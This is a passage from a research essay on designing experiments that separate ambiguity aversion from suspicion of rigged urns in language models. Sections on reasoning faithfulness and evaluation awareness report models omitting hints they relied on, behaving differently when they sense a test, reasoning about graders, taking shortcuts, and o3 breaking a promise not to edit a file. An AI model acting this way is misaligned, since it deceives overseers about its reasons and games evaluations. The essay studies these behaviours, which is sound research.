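An experimenter can also make the filler's motives irrelevant by having a fair coin pick the color the agent bets on. This is the coin bet described earlier, which Howard Raiffa proposed in 1961 as an objection to Ellsberg. The agent has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn holds. A hostile filler who can't see the coin can't lower this chance, even by changing the contents at the last moment. A suspicious agent that trusts the coin is therefore indifferent between this bet and a bet on a known urn with even odds. If the known urn holds 47 winning balls in 100, the agent should prefer the coin bet.

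A maxmin agent's choice depends on when it looks for the worst case. If its credal set runs from 0.44 to 0.56 and it evaluates the coin and the bet together, it values them at 0.5, as explained earlier. If it evaluates the bet on each color separately after the toss, each bet is worth 0.44, so their average is also 0.44.

| Option | Bet-dependent suspicion | Maxmin rule, coin and bet together | Maxmin rule, each color after the toss |
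|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown urn, color known to the filler | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Unknown urn, color picked by a private coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Known urn with 47 winning balls | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

If an agent still takes the known urn in the last row after a private toss, it is not acting on suspicion of the filler. If it takes the unknown urn, it could be suspicious, or it could be following the maxmin rule and valuing the toss and the bet together.

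The test can separate suspicion from the maxmin rule only if the coin is tossed before the draw and the agent sees the result before choosing an urn. If the coin is tossed after the draw, the agent has an even chance of holding the right color whichever ball came out, so even an agent that values each stage separately should value the bet at one half. The filler must not see the result until after the draw, because a suspicious agent that has to announce its color would again value the bet at 0.44.

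### How people value the coin

The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues is directly relevant to the order of valuation, because one of its two videos explained the odds before the toss and the other explained the odds after it. Subjects who weren't offered the coin bet could still imagine a coin and then name a color. The table shows the share of subjects who chose the known urn, which had 49 winning balls. It adds the groups that watched only one video to the results given earlier.

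| Videos shown | Imagined coin only | Coin bet available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% |
| Odds before the toss | 27% | 29% |
| Odds after the toss | not tested | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% |

Among subjects who could only imagine the coin, 27% chose the known urn after seeing only the first video, compared with 58% after seeing both. The groups had 44 and 60 members, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap, although the researchers did not plan this comparison. The second video gives a suspicious person no new reason to avoid the unknown urn, since an imagined toss is still private, but it does give one to someone who values each color separately after the toss. The result therefore fits a credal set better than suspicion. It may also reflect some confusion, because 17% of the subjects who watched videos about the imagined coin said their preferences had become less clear, compared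 with 3% of those with a real coin bet.

The coin bet should have appealed to anyone who feared a rigged urn, because the coin landed only after the draw and nobody could have stacked the urn against the result. Yet among subjects who had seen no video, only 26% chose the coin bet, and offering it did not significantly reduce the share who chose the known urn. After the video about the odds before the toss, 67% chose it. Many people apparently don't see what the coin does until someone explains it, so an experimenter has to check that a chooser understands it before drawing conclusions about suspicion.

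In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li varied whether the randomizing came before or after the draw. The known bag held one red and one blue chip, and the unknown bag held two chips of unknown color. A win from the unknown bag paid €10.20 instead of €10, so tie-breaking could not explain choosing the known bag. In the control group, 84 people picked a color and then a bag, and about half took the known bag.

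The other groups chose a bag for red and a bag for blue, and a die decided which choice would count. For some people, the die was rolled first and its result stayed in a sealed envelope until they had chosen. For others, it was rolled after the draw. If people value each color separately once the die has landed, the sealed-envelope groups should have avoided the unknown bag as much as the control group did, but they avoided it less. In all four groups that used a die, between 25% and 29% took the known bag for both colors.

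Baillon and colleagues infer that about half of the ambiguity-averse people treated the die and the two bets as one package, regardless of the order, while the other half considered each bet alone. The private coin would therefore identify only some of the people who follow the maxmin rule, and the rest would act as a suspicious person does. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and Schnedler, which Dominiak and Duersch cite, found even less interest in randomizing. Its ambiguity-averse subjects were mostly neutral toward mixtures of bets, and some disliked them.

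A follow-up by Baillon and colleagues, designed for another purpose, also tested suspicion. In one group, people made their single choice before anyone had prepared the unknown bag. A suspicious person should fear this situation most, because the filler could act after hearing the bet. Baillon and colleagues found no evidence that these people chose differently from those whose bag was ready beforehand. If one bag served the whole room, as in the main study, the filler could not have stacked it against people who had picked different colors. Even then, anyone who suspected cheating would have had more reason to worry than if the bag had been filled before they chose.

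## Whether a model's own words show suspicion

Changing who fills the urn tests suspicion indirectly. A researcher can also ask a language model, in separate runs, how likely a red draw is, why it chose the known urn, and whether it thinks someone rigged the other urn.

The wording of the questions matters because a suspicious agent's probability of red depends on its bet. The agent described earlier, which expects to win with probability 0.44 whichever color it bets on, should put the probability of red at 0.5 before it bets and at 0.44 after it bets on red.

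| Question about the unknown urn | Maxmin rule | Fixed pessimism about red | Bet-dependent suspicion | Copied answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is red, if you haven't bet? | 0.44 to 0.56, or a number in that range | 0.44 | 0.50 | Probably 0.50 |
| How likely is a bet on red to win? | The same | 0.44 | 0.44 | Probably 0.50 |
| How likely is a bet on black to win? | The same | 0.56 | 0.44 | Probably 0.50 |
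| Might someone stack the urn against your bet? | No particular reason to think so | No, but red is scarce | Yes | Depends on the text it learned from |

If a researcher asks only about the chance of red, an answer of "50%" therefore gives no evidence about bet-dependent suspicion. Asking about the chance of winning is more useful. Suppose a model says it has a 50% chance of winning from the unknown urn whichever color it bets on, but consistently prefers a known urn with 45 winning balls in 100. An expected-utility agent with that belief would choose the unknown urn. If the stated 50% guides the model's choice, a suspicious prior can't explain why it avoids the unknown urn. But the model may write "50%" because there are two colors and choose its urn in some other way, in which case the answer is little evidence of why it avoids the unknown urn.

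### When the stated number doesn't guide the choice

In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) compared the stated probabilities and choices of eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. Each model made 100 blocks of six investment decisions. A bond always paid $3, and a stock either paid $10 or lost $10. In each block, the stock was either good, with a 75% chance of paying $10, or bad, with a 25% chance, and the model had to work out which from the results.

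Before each decision, the model looked at an image and described the memories the image brought to mind. The instructions made clear that the image had nothing to do with the investment. The model then chose, saw how the stock had done, and stated the probability that the stock was good.

Zheng sorted the images into ten groups by how positive they were. More positive images raised the share of stock choices by an average of 1.68 percentage points per group, or about 15 points from the lowest group to the highest. Zheng reports 16.8 points by multiplying the average by ten, but there are only nine steps between the groups. The stated probabilities stayed close to the correct values and rose by only about 0.03 points per group, which could be due to chance.

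The model stated its probability only after seeing the stock's result, so an image might have changed its belief at the moment of choice, with the effect fading before the model stated its probability. Zheng therefore ran a version in which the model stated its probability first. The images now had a small effect on the stated probabilities but a much larger one on the choices. The effect on choices was still larger when Zheng told the models to base their decision only on their stated probability.

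Part of the gap depends on the standard Zheng used. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars, so an agent that cares only about expected dollars should buy it when *p* is above 0.8. The models bought it more often than they would have under that rule. A constant taste for risk could explain this, but not why models that stated the same probability bought more stock after a cheerful image than after a grim one.

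An urn prompt might have a similar effect without any images. Words such as "unknown" or "stranger" could make a model more cautious while its stated chance of winning stays at 50%. If the model then chose the known urn because of the wording, it would look like an agent with a credal set or with a suspicion it doesn't report.

Stated probabilities still help predict choices to some extent. In Zheng's data, when a model's stated probability was 10 points higher, it chose the stock roughly 10 points more often on the next trial. The images also had less effect on the GPT-5 models, and on all the models when they reported more confidence in their estimates. Experimenters therefore need to measure how far the stated probability guides choices in the model they are testing.

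Ambiguity aversion complicates that measurement because it is itself a gap between a stated probability and a choice. The agent in the smooth model believes its chance of winning is 0.50 but chooses as if it were 0.479. To tell this gap apart from one that arises because an AI model's stated probability plays no part in its choice, a researcher needs a baseline from bets whose odds are known but must be worked out. If the AI model's choices match its stated probabilities on those bets, and only on the unknown urn does it choose as if its chance were lower than stated, then the stated 50% is good evidence against a suspicious prior.

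A model can also act against a fact that it reports correctly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, had to find its way through a grid drawn in text. In three examples, it correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour in Claude Mythos 5, a much larger model. In simulated cyberattack tests, it often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

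Reasoning before acting seems to help a model act on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues used a model's internal activations to estimate its beliefs, and its moves to estimate how much it valued each position. Compared with the best move given those beliefs, the model's moves lost an average of 0.467 in value without reasoning and 0.268 with it. These figures are rough, because the estimated values predicted only 45% of new moves after reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A researcher should probably let a model reason before it picks an urn, and should expect some mismatch between its beliefs and choices even then.

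### Reasons for the choice

A model that reasons in writing may say that it avoided the unknown urn because someone could have rigged it. That may not be the real reason, because written reasoning often leaves out what drove an answer. Researchers test for such omissions by putting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that relies on the hint mentions it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Reasoning models still do this more often than models that answer without extended reasoning.

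A model's reasoning is also more faithful on some tasks than on others. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work in which faithfulness varied with the model, the question and the structure of the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well, but that a model can go on writing long after it has settled on an answer. Picking an urn takes very little reasoning, so the reasons a model gives for its choice are more likely to be an afterthought than its steps in a hard calculation would be.

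Okcu and colleagues measured when a model settles on its choice. They stopped gpt-oss-20b at many points in its reasoning and made it pick a direction immediately. Its pick typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could find where the text committed to a move. The pick had settled before that point in 99.87% of these decisions, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier.

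A researcher could interrupt a model's reasoning about urns in the same way. If the model picks the known urn before it has written about rigging, the suspicion may be a justification added later, or a belief the model held from the start but took a while to write down. Okcu and colleagues found that when they moved a passage of reasoning from one decision to another, its action tended to move with it, so the text has some influence. Inserting a passage about rigging might therefore make a model avoid the unknown urn. That would show that such words can change the choice, but not that they caused the original one.

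A better check is to change the fact that the model gave as its reason. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes such a test, which checks whether the model's behavior then changes as its reasoning implies. If a model writes that it avoids the unknown urn because whoever filled it might cheat, the researcher can seal the urn before anyone knows the winning color. If the model still avoids the urn but now gives a different reason, it probably wasn't acting on the first one.

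A model's silence about rigging is weak evidence too, because a model that rarely mentions the hints it uses might also leave out a suspicion. And a model may mention rigging without suspecting it, since people discussing Ellsberg's bet often raise the possibility and the model may have learned to repeat it.

None of the three urn projects described earlier asked the models whether they thought the urn was rigged, and no other known study has looked for this suspicion in urn tasks. Bini and colleagues collected a short explanation with each choice, and Helzner collected written assessments of each gamble. As a first step, anyone with access to those texts could search them for mentions of cheating.

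### Being tested and being cheated

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An urn bet with a made-up prize looks at least as much like a test as that one did.

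A model can believe that it is being tested without expecting to be cheated, so that belief does not by itself support the suspicious reading. A suspicious prior lowers the chance of winning from the unknown urn, but a tester usually wants to learn how the model chooses and gains nothing if the model loses the bet. A model could therefore be certain that it is in an experiment and still give red and black an even chance.

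Test awareness could affect the choice in other ways. A model that recognizes Ellsberg's problem might take the known urn because most people do, or look for the answer that fits expected utility theory. It might also conclude that nobody will draw a ball and that the choice doesn't matter. The model could write "this is probably a test" in any of these cases, so a researcher can't use that sentence alone to predict which urn it will choose or explain why.

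Evidence from other tasks suggests that the supposed purpose of a test matters more than the fact of being tested. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how AI agents respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Describing what the evaluation measured had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed the rate in opposite directions.

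A quick experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempted the model to cheat, and the share of runs with a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. But the line described the task as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which also hinted at what the testers wanted to see. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

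What a model believes about its grader can have an even larger effect. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what the grader rewarded and what the company's leaders wanted. They used training rather than stating the beliefs in the prompt because a model might treat such a statement as a sign of a test. In one task, the model had to promise not to edit a file it needed to edit to finish its work. A version of OpenAI's o3 broke the promise in 87% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, according to 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), a Chinese news article about the study. A similar experiment could train one copy of a model to believe that experimenters stack their urns and another to believe that they don't. If the two copies chose alike, suspicion would be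 an unlikely cause of the avoidance.

A model can also recognize a test but misjudge what it rewards. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes this in models that reason about how someone will grade or monitor them. In one test scenario, such reasoning appeared in 54.9% of samples late in one phase of o3's training but only 2.7% by the time OpenAI released the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model had stopped thinking about grading or only stopped writing about it. A model that picks an urn without mentioning a test may therefore still be responding to one.

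In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a scoring system linked test awareness to a specific choice or action in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says almost nothing about the direction or size of the effect. In an urn experiment, the researcher could measure both by varying the stated purpose between runs, for instance by calling it a test of rational choice in some and a test of resemblance to people in others. If the model's choices shift to match the stated purpose, it is probably giving the answer it thinks the tester wants.

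### Trust in other players and in the prize

Trust games come closer to measuring whether a model expects to be cheated. In *Social Priors* (2026), a model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount sent triples, and the other player may return some of it. The study measures both how much the model sends and how much it expects back. It compares "prosocial" and "antisocial" versions of models, which had seen AI users described in different ways.

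With no record of the other player's behavior, the prosocial models expected more money back than the antisocial ones and sent more, whether the other player was a person, a user of an AI assistant or an AI agent. After ten exchanges in which the other player had reciprocated, the antisocial models still sent only $3.70 on average to a user of an AI assistant, compared with $7.30 to a person described in general terms. The prosocial models sent about $8.60 to both. When the other player was a device with a good record, the two kinds of model sent almost the same amount, $8.90 and $9.00.

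The contrast between users and devices resembles the one that the suspicious reading predicts between an urn filled by a stranger and one filled by a machine. Researchers could give both tasks to the same models. If suspicion drives the urn choice, the models that expect the least back from other players should avoid a stranger's urn the most, and the models should differ less when a machine fills the urn.

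A model might also doubt that the experimenter will pay. Searches in December 2026 found no direct test of whether models believe promises of payment. The closest work is *Artificial Effort* (2026), which tests whether language models perform differently when offered money for each correct answer, although they never receive any. An effect would show that models respond to talk of payment, but they could do so without expecting to be paid.

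Doubt about payment doesn't by itself favor the known urn. If a model sees only a one-in-ten chance that the experimenter will pay a winner, a bet with an even chance of winning gives it a 0.05 chance of the prize from either urn. A suspicious or maxmin agent that values the unknown urn at 0.44 would still prefer the known one, by 0.05 to 0.044. The doubt does reduce the expected loss from a bad choice, which makes a copied or careless answer more likely. It could explain avoidance of the unknown urn only if the model expected the experimenter to pay less reliably on that urn, and a researcher can ask the model about that directly.

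## An experiment that would separate the readings

A model's written statements about its beliefs are uncertain evidence, so an experiment has to rely mainly on the model's choices. Several changes to the urn bet can together separate all the explanations, though no single change can. The design proposed below combines methods from published experiments, and no known study has run all of it on an AI system.

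In every run, the model makes one choice in a fresh context. The unknown urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the prize is the same for both urns.

### What each reading predicts

The table shows what five idealized models would choose. It uses the numbers from earlier examples: a credal set from 0.44 to 0.56, a fixed 0.44 chance of red, and a 0.44 chance for either color when someone could stack the urn against the bet. In every row after the first two, the known urn has 47 winning balls in 100, so tie-breaking can't explain choosing it.

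| Change to the bet | Credal set with maxmin rule | Fixed pessimism about red | Bet-dependent suspicion | Indifference | Habit or imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None: red wins, known urn at 50 | Known | Known | Known | Known, if ties go that way | Known |
| Color swap in a fresh context, known urn at 50 | Known | Unknown | Known | Known, if ties go that way | Known |
| Lower known chance | Known | Known for red, unknown for black | Known | Unknown | Known, unless the unfamiliar number breaks the habit |
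| Neutral filler, urn sealed before the color is assigned | Known | Known for red, unknown for black | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Friendly filler who hears the bet first | Unclear: the set may shift | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Private coin picks the color | Known, if the model judges each color after the toss | Known for red, unknown for black | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Unknown urn with at least 50 winning balls | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Known |

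Each reading predicts a different pattern of choices across the table. The color swap distinguishes fixed pessimism from the other readings, the lower known chance distinguishes indifference, and the last row distinguishes habit. The credal set and bet-dependent suspicion differ most clearly when a neutral party fills and seals the urn, so that condition needs the most careful design.

The private coin is a useful check for a suspicious single prior if the model keeps taking the known urn. If the model switches, the result is inconclusive, because a maxmin agent may evaluate the toss and the bet together.

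An agent that follows the smooth model could also make the choices in the first column, so a language model that fits this column may not have a credal set.

### Crossing the range with the filler

The central part of the design varies both the range of possible contents and who or what fills the urn. The researcher can set the range as Chew, Miao and Zhong (2017) did in *Partial Ambiguity*, where they told subjects that a deck of 100 cards held between 50 − *n* and 50 + *n* red ones. A wide range might run from 30 to 70 red balls and a narrow one from 45 to 55.

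The hostile filler gains whenever the model loses, and learns the winning color before filling the urn. The disinterested filler gains nothing either way and seals the urn before anyone knows the winning color. Both must stay within the stated range.

Suppose a suspicious agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a hostile filler will use the fewest winning balls allowed, and otherwise expects even odds. It puts its chance of winning at 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.44 with the wide range and 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.485 with the narrow one. A maxmin agent, which judges a bet by the lowest probability in its credal set, would use the same two numbers if its set covered the middle 30% of whatever range the researcher states. That set runs from 0.44 to 0.56 for the wide range and from 0.485 to 0.515 for the narrow one.

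| Filler | Stated range | Value under the maxmin rule | Value under bet-dependent suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 30 to 70 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Hostile | 45 to 55 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| Disinterested | 30 to 70 | 0.440 | 0.500 |
| Disinterested | 45 to 55 | 0.485 | 0.500 |

Under suspicion, the range matters only when the filler is hostile, because only a hostile filler would exploit it, whereas under a credal set it matters with either filler. The experiment therefore tests whether narrowing the range changes the model's choices when the filler is disinterested, and the researcher doesn't need to know how suspicious or cautious the model is. Offering known urns with between 40 and 50 winning balls should reveal such a change whether the aversion is weak or strong.

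The hostile conditions mainly check that the model is paying attention. Even a normally indifferent agent should expect a stacked urn if it believes an opponent has heard its bet. If a model ignores the range even then, it may be ignoring the numbers altogether, and its choices when a disinterested party fills the urn reveal little about its beliefs.

These four conditions can't distinguish a suspicious model from an indifferent one, since both should treat the sealed urn as a fair bet and the hostile filler's urn as a bad one. The researcher therefore also needs prompts that don't mention a filler, like the one Tak and colleagues used. Given such a prompt, a suspicious model should choose somewhat as it would if the filler were hostile, while an indifferent model should treat the urn as a fair bet.

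Red and black must each be the winning color in half of the trials. When the range narrows, a model whose single prior makes red scarce will value a bet on red more and a bet on black less. In an experiment that used only red, the increase could look like evidence of a credal set. Averaging over the two colors cancels out the changes.

A model that dislikes complicated bets might also prefer a narrow range because it has fewer possible mixes. Another design by Chew and colleagues can test this. The number of red cards lies either between 0 and *n* or between 100 − *n* and 100. With *n* at 5, there are 12 possible mixes, about as many as the 11 in the range from 45 to 55. But the deck might hold no winning cards. A model that only counts possibilities should treat the two decks alike, while one that guards against a bad mix should avoid the deck with the extreme mixes much more than the other.

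The results may also fall between the two predictions. If narrowing the range matters with both fillers but more with the hostile one, the model could have both a credal set and some suspicion, or a credal set that widens when it faces an opponent. In either case, suspicion of the filler can't explain the effect with a disinterested filler.

### Making the filler credible

Telling a model that the person filling the urn is disinterested may not convince it. In *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity* (Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues, 2026), a team member completed each urn at random without knowing what bets the human participants had submitted, but the participants had to take this on trust.

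Cryptography can replace some of that trust. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a short code. The code is easy to compute, but finding another input with the same code is practically impossible. Publishing the code therefore commits someone to the input without revealing it. *Towards reliable and transparent vaccine phase III trials with smart contracts* (2021) explains this method for clinical trials, together with a way for two parties who don't trust each other to toss a coin. Applied to the urn, the procedure could be:

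1. The filler chooses the number of red balls, *R*. Balls 1 to *R* are red, and the rest are black.
2. The researcher combines *R* with a long random number, called a mask, and shows the model the hash of the two. The researcher also commits, in the same way, to a secret bit (0 or 1) and a secret number from 0 to 99.
3. The model generates its own random bit, and the researcher reveals theirs. Red wins if the bits match, and black wins if they differ.
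4. The model chooses an urn.
5. The model generates a random number from 0 to 99. The researcher reveals their secret number and adds the two. The last two digits of the sum, plus one, give the number of the ball drawn.
6. The researcher reveals *R* and the masks, and anyone can recompute the hashes.

In the hostile-filler condition, the researcher tosses the coin first and tells the filler the result. The two conditions then use the same setup and differ only in the filler's motive and what the filler knows.

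The mask is necessary because *R* has so few possible values that a model able to run code could otherwise hash every number from 0 to 100 and find the match. *A Fair, Traceable, Auditable and Participatory Randomization Tool for Legal Systems* (2020) uses a mask for the same reason. Step 5 uses a method from *Randomization and Fair Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) to draw the ball, in which several parties commit to numbers and then add them up. This method stops a researcher from rigging the draw after sealing the urn honestly.

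The joint coin toss is random as long as at least one party is honest and chooses its bit unpredictably. Language models are poor at making random choices unaided, and a researcher who had run the same model a thousand times might know that it usually writes "1". The model should therefore use a software tool to generate its bit and its number.

The researcher can also show the model the program that fills the urn. Language models can use such information. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code, and the models wrote programs that analyzed that code and adapted to it. In the urn experiment, the model could check whether the program ever receives the winning color. It could also run the program on invented data, but not on the real data, because that would reveal the urn's contents.

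The program must not set the mix with an ordinary random number generator, because the model could then work out the odds. *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?* (Li, Fairley and Fenneman, 2024) surveys 69 studies and lists several alternatives. Some researchers had an uninvolved person fill the urn (in one study, an author's four-year-old son). Others used facts that participants didn't know, such as the decimals of a temperature reading, the meaning of a foreign phrase or the movement of a foreign stock index.

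A language model may have learned many of those facts, or that temperature decimals are close to evenly spread. A better source for the program might be an unpublished record with no obvious distribution, such as the share of rainy days at a small weather station, scaled to fit the stated range. The model's prior might still favor some numbers over others, but the coin toss determines which color those numbers favor.

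Li and colleagues also tested four ways of filling the urn on 233 students and found no significant differences in ambiguity aversion. They recommend the simplest, in which the experimenter fills the urn and participants pick the winning color. That may work well for measuring how averse people are, but it would not separate aversion from suspicion because, as they acknowledge, a participant may still suspect an experimenter who knows which color most people prefer.

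### What a distrustful model could still doubt

Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that humans control much of what AI systems remember and perceive, and that researchers routinely test them on made-up scenarios. A distrustful model could therefore doubt that the filling program it read was the one that ran, that its tool had reported the hash correctly, or that anyone would pay the prize. The author knows of no way for a language model to check a cryptographic key without an external tool. Hashes have the same problem in practice, because a model that checks one with a tool has to trust the tool.

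The model also cannot check the hash before it chooses, because the researcher reveals the urn's contents only afterward. Earlier rounds in which the contents matched the hash could build trust, but they would teach the model what mixes to expect. To avoid this, the researcher could demonstrate the procedure by committing to words instead of urn contents.

These doubts bias the experiment toward finding a credal set, because a suspicious model that doesn't believe in the seal will also avoid the sealed urn and will still be reassured by the narrower range. The researcher therefore needs a separate test of whether the model believes in the seal.

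The researcher can offer the model two urns that each start with 50 red and 50 black balls. The first is sealed, but an opponent can replace balls in the second after hearing the bet. The sealed urn's contents are unambiguous, so a model that trusts the seal should strictly prefer that urn. A model that will accept a few fewer winning balls to get the sealed urn trusts the seal more than one that chooses it only when both urns start with the same number. If the model treats the two urns alike, the researcher shouldn't treat its choices with the disinterested filler as evidence of a credal set.

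Asking the model whether it finds the set-up believable is less reliable. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) reports that larger, newer models found most scenarios in MASK, an honesty test, unconvincing. But the paper also notes that a model may not think about realism until asked, and that asking is a strong nudge. The researcher should ask this question in separate runs so that it can't affect the urn choices.

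Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes special tags for statements that a company commits to keep true. Only designated staff could use the tags, and the company would filter them out of users' messages and train its models to recognize them. A developer with this policy could put the statement about the sealed urn inside the tags in some runs and outside them in others. If a model avoided the urn less when the statement was inside the tags, distrust would explain at least part of its avoidance.

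Using the tags would also require the company to run a real urn and pay a real prize. The prize could be money for a cause the model chooses, a form of payment that Redwood Research suggests for agreements with AI systems. But the draft policy reserves the tags for rare cases in which distrust would be harmful, and a company may not consider an urn bet important enough. The model would also have to believe that the company follows the policy.

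### Why sample draws settle little

A simpler but weaker test would let the model watch draws from the unknown urn and see whether its avoidance fades. Avoidance should fade as the model learns about the mix, whether it is averse to ambiguity or has a pessimistic prior.

The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley developed, describes how a credal set can narrow with evidence. His standard example, which Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, retells, is a closed bag of colored marbles. After *k* reds in *N* draws, the probability that the next draw is red lies between

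*k*/(*N* + *s*) and (*k* + *s*)/(*N* + *s*).

The number *s* acts like a count of imaginary earlier draws. The lower limit is calculated as if none of them were red, and the upper limit as if all were. In Walley's example, one of six draws is red, so with *s* at 2 the limits are 1/8 and 3/8. Lee confirms this in a worked example for the statistical software R.

The comparison is with a single pessimistic prior, Beta(1,2), which is equivalent to starting from complete ignorance and then seeing one red ball and two black ones. After *k* reds in *N* draws, it gives red a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*N* + 3).

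| Draws seen | Credal set for red, *s* = 2 | Beta(1,2) prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.333 |
| 5 reds in 10 | 0.417 to 0.583 | 0.462 |
| 50 reds in 100 | 0.490 to 0.510 | 0.495 |

A maxmin agent values a bet on red at the lower limit. After 10 draws, it values the bet at 0.417 and the pessimist values it at 0.462, so a known urn with 44 winning balls out of 100 would separate the two agents. After 100 draws, the values are 0.4902 and 0.4951, and no known urn with 100 balls gives a chance of winning between them.

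The numbers also depend on *s*, which the researcher doesn't know. According to *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022), Walley suggests a value of at most 2. After five reds in ten draws, the maxmin agent with *s* at 1 values red at 5/11 (0.455), very close to the pessimist's 0.462. A single value of *s* may not suit every sample. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that with *s* at 2, the model learns too fast when an event has never occurred.

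More draws wouldn't solve the problem. A pessimist whose prior is equivalent to having seen two black balls and almost no red ones gives red a probability of almost exactly *k*/(*N* + 2), which is the maxmin agent's lower limit for *s* = 2, whatever the sample. Swapping the colors can still identify this pessimist, who should overvalue black. But if the pessimism applies to whichever color the agent bets on, its choices will match the maxmin agent's for both colors after any number of draws.

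Avoidance that doesn't fade would be more informative. A model that has seen 50 reds in 100 draws has little reason to expect an unlucky mix, but it may still suspect that someone will change the urn before the draw that counts. If it stops avoiding the urn once the researcher seals it, suspicion is a likely cause, but habit is more likely if the avoidance persists.

### Disguises, option order and the number of runs

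Memorized answers could affect any condition, so each one needs versions that don't resemble Ellsberg's problem. The researcher can replace the urns with boxes of tickets, use invented words for the colors, and change the total from 100 to a number such as 62. More elaborate disguises can introduce new beliefs. A story about two delivery companies, for instance, may bring in beliefs about how often parcels arrive late. Plain objects with made-up labels are safer, especially if the researcher assigns the labels at random.

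The researcher should also randomize which urn comes first, which letter labels it, and which color wins.

If the runs are independent, the 95% margin of error for the share of runs in which the AI chooses the known urn is at most 0.98/√*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. For a margin of 5 percentage points, 385 runs are enough.

More runs are needed to test whether narrowing the range changes the share more with a hostile filler than with a disinterested one, because this comparison combines the errors from four conditions. The margin of error is at most 1.96/√*n*, with *n* runs in each condition. For a margin of 10 points, the researcher needs 385 runs per condition, or 1,540 in all. Repeating this for six known urns brings the total to 9,240, well below the 25,920 calls in the study of choices and prices described earlier.

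Runs that share a wording may not be independent. Suppose the researcher writes 50 versions of the prompt and runs each eight times. If the model always gives the same answer to the same version, the 400 runs contain only 50 independent answers, and the margin of error for one condition is about 14 points instead of 5. In that case, writing more versions helps more than repeating the same ones. Each version should appear in all four conditions, so that differences between wordings largely cancel out.

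### Agents with known beliefs

Before interpreting a model's results, the researcher should check that the experiment can detect each explanation when it is true. This requires control agents trained to choose in a known way, such as small networks or copies of the language model under test.

Some of these dispositions are easy to train. An agent rewarded for winning should learn to treat red and black as equally likely if it trains on urns where the two colors are equally common on average. If red instead averages 44 balls in 100, the agent should learn a fixed pessimism about red. To instill the habit of choosing the known urn, the researcher can train a copy of the language model on many retellings of Ellsberg's problem in which that urn is the answer.

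For bet-dependent suspicion, the researcher can adapt the hostile training environment that Grau-Moya and colleagues built. It multiplies the normal probability of each outcome by e^(β*V*), where *V* is the value the agent gives that outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A negative β makes good outcomes rarer. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a bet with even odds pays off with probability

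e^β/(e^β + 1).

With β at −1, that probability is only 0.27. With β at about −0.24, it is 0.44 for both colors, the value used in the examples above. The environment should tilt the odds only for the unknown urn, and only when the filler has heard the bet. Otherwise the agent would learn to distrust known odds too, or never learn that a sealed urn is safe.

The maxmin agent needs a different method, because training an agent to maximize its average reward tends to make it act as if it had a single prior. The researcher could calculate what the maxmin rule recommends in many urn problems and train a model to imitate those choices. The researcher could also train a group of agents that disagree about unfamiliar urns, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did, but value each bet at the lowest of the agents' estimates instead of letting a top-level agent learn how to use those estimates.

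Someone who doesn't know how the researcher trained each agent should then classify the agents from their choices. With five types, guessing would get about one in five right. The prompts should be worded in ways the agents haven't seen, so that a correct classification doesn't depend on memorized prompts.

The most useful control may be an agent trained to expect cheating even when the urn is sealed. When someone with no stake in the outcome fills the urn, this agent should choose much as the maxmin agent does. If the test with the two half-red urns doesn't detect its distrust, the experiment can't reliably tell a credal set from suspicion in a language model either.
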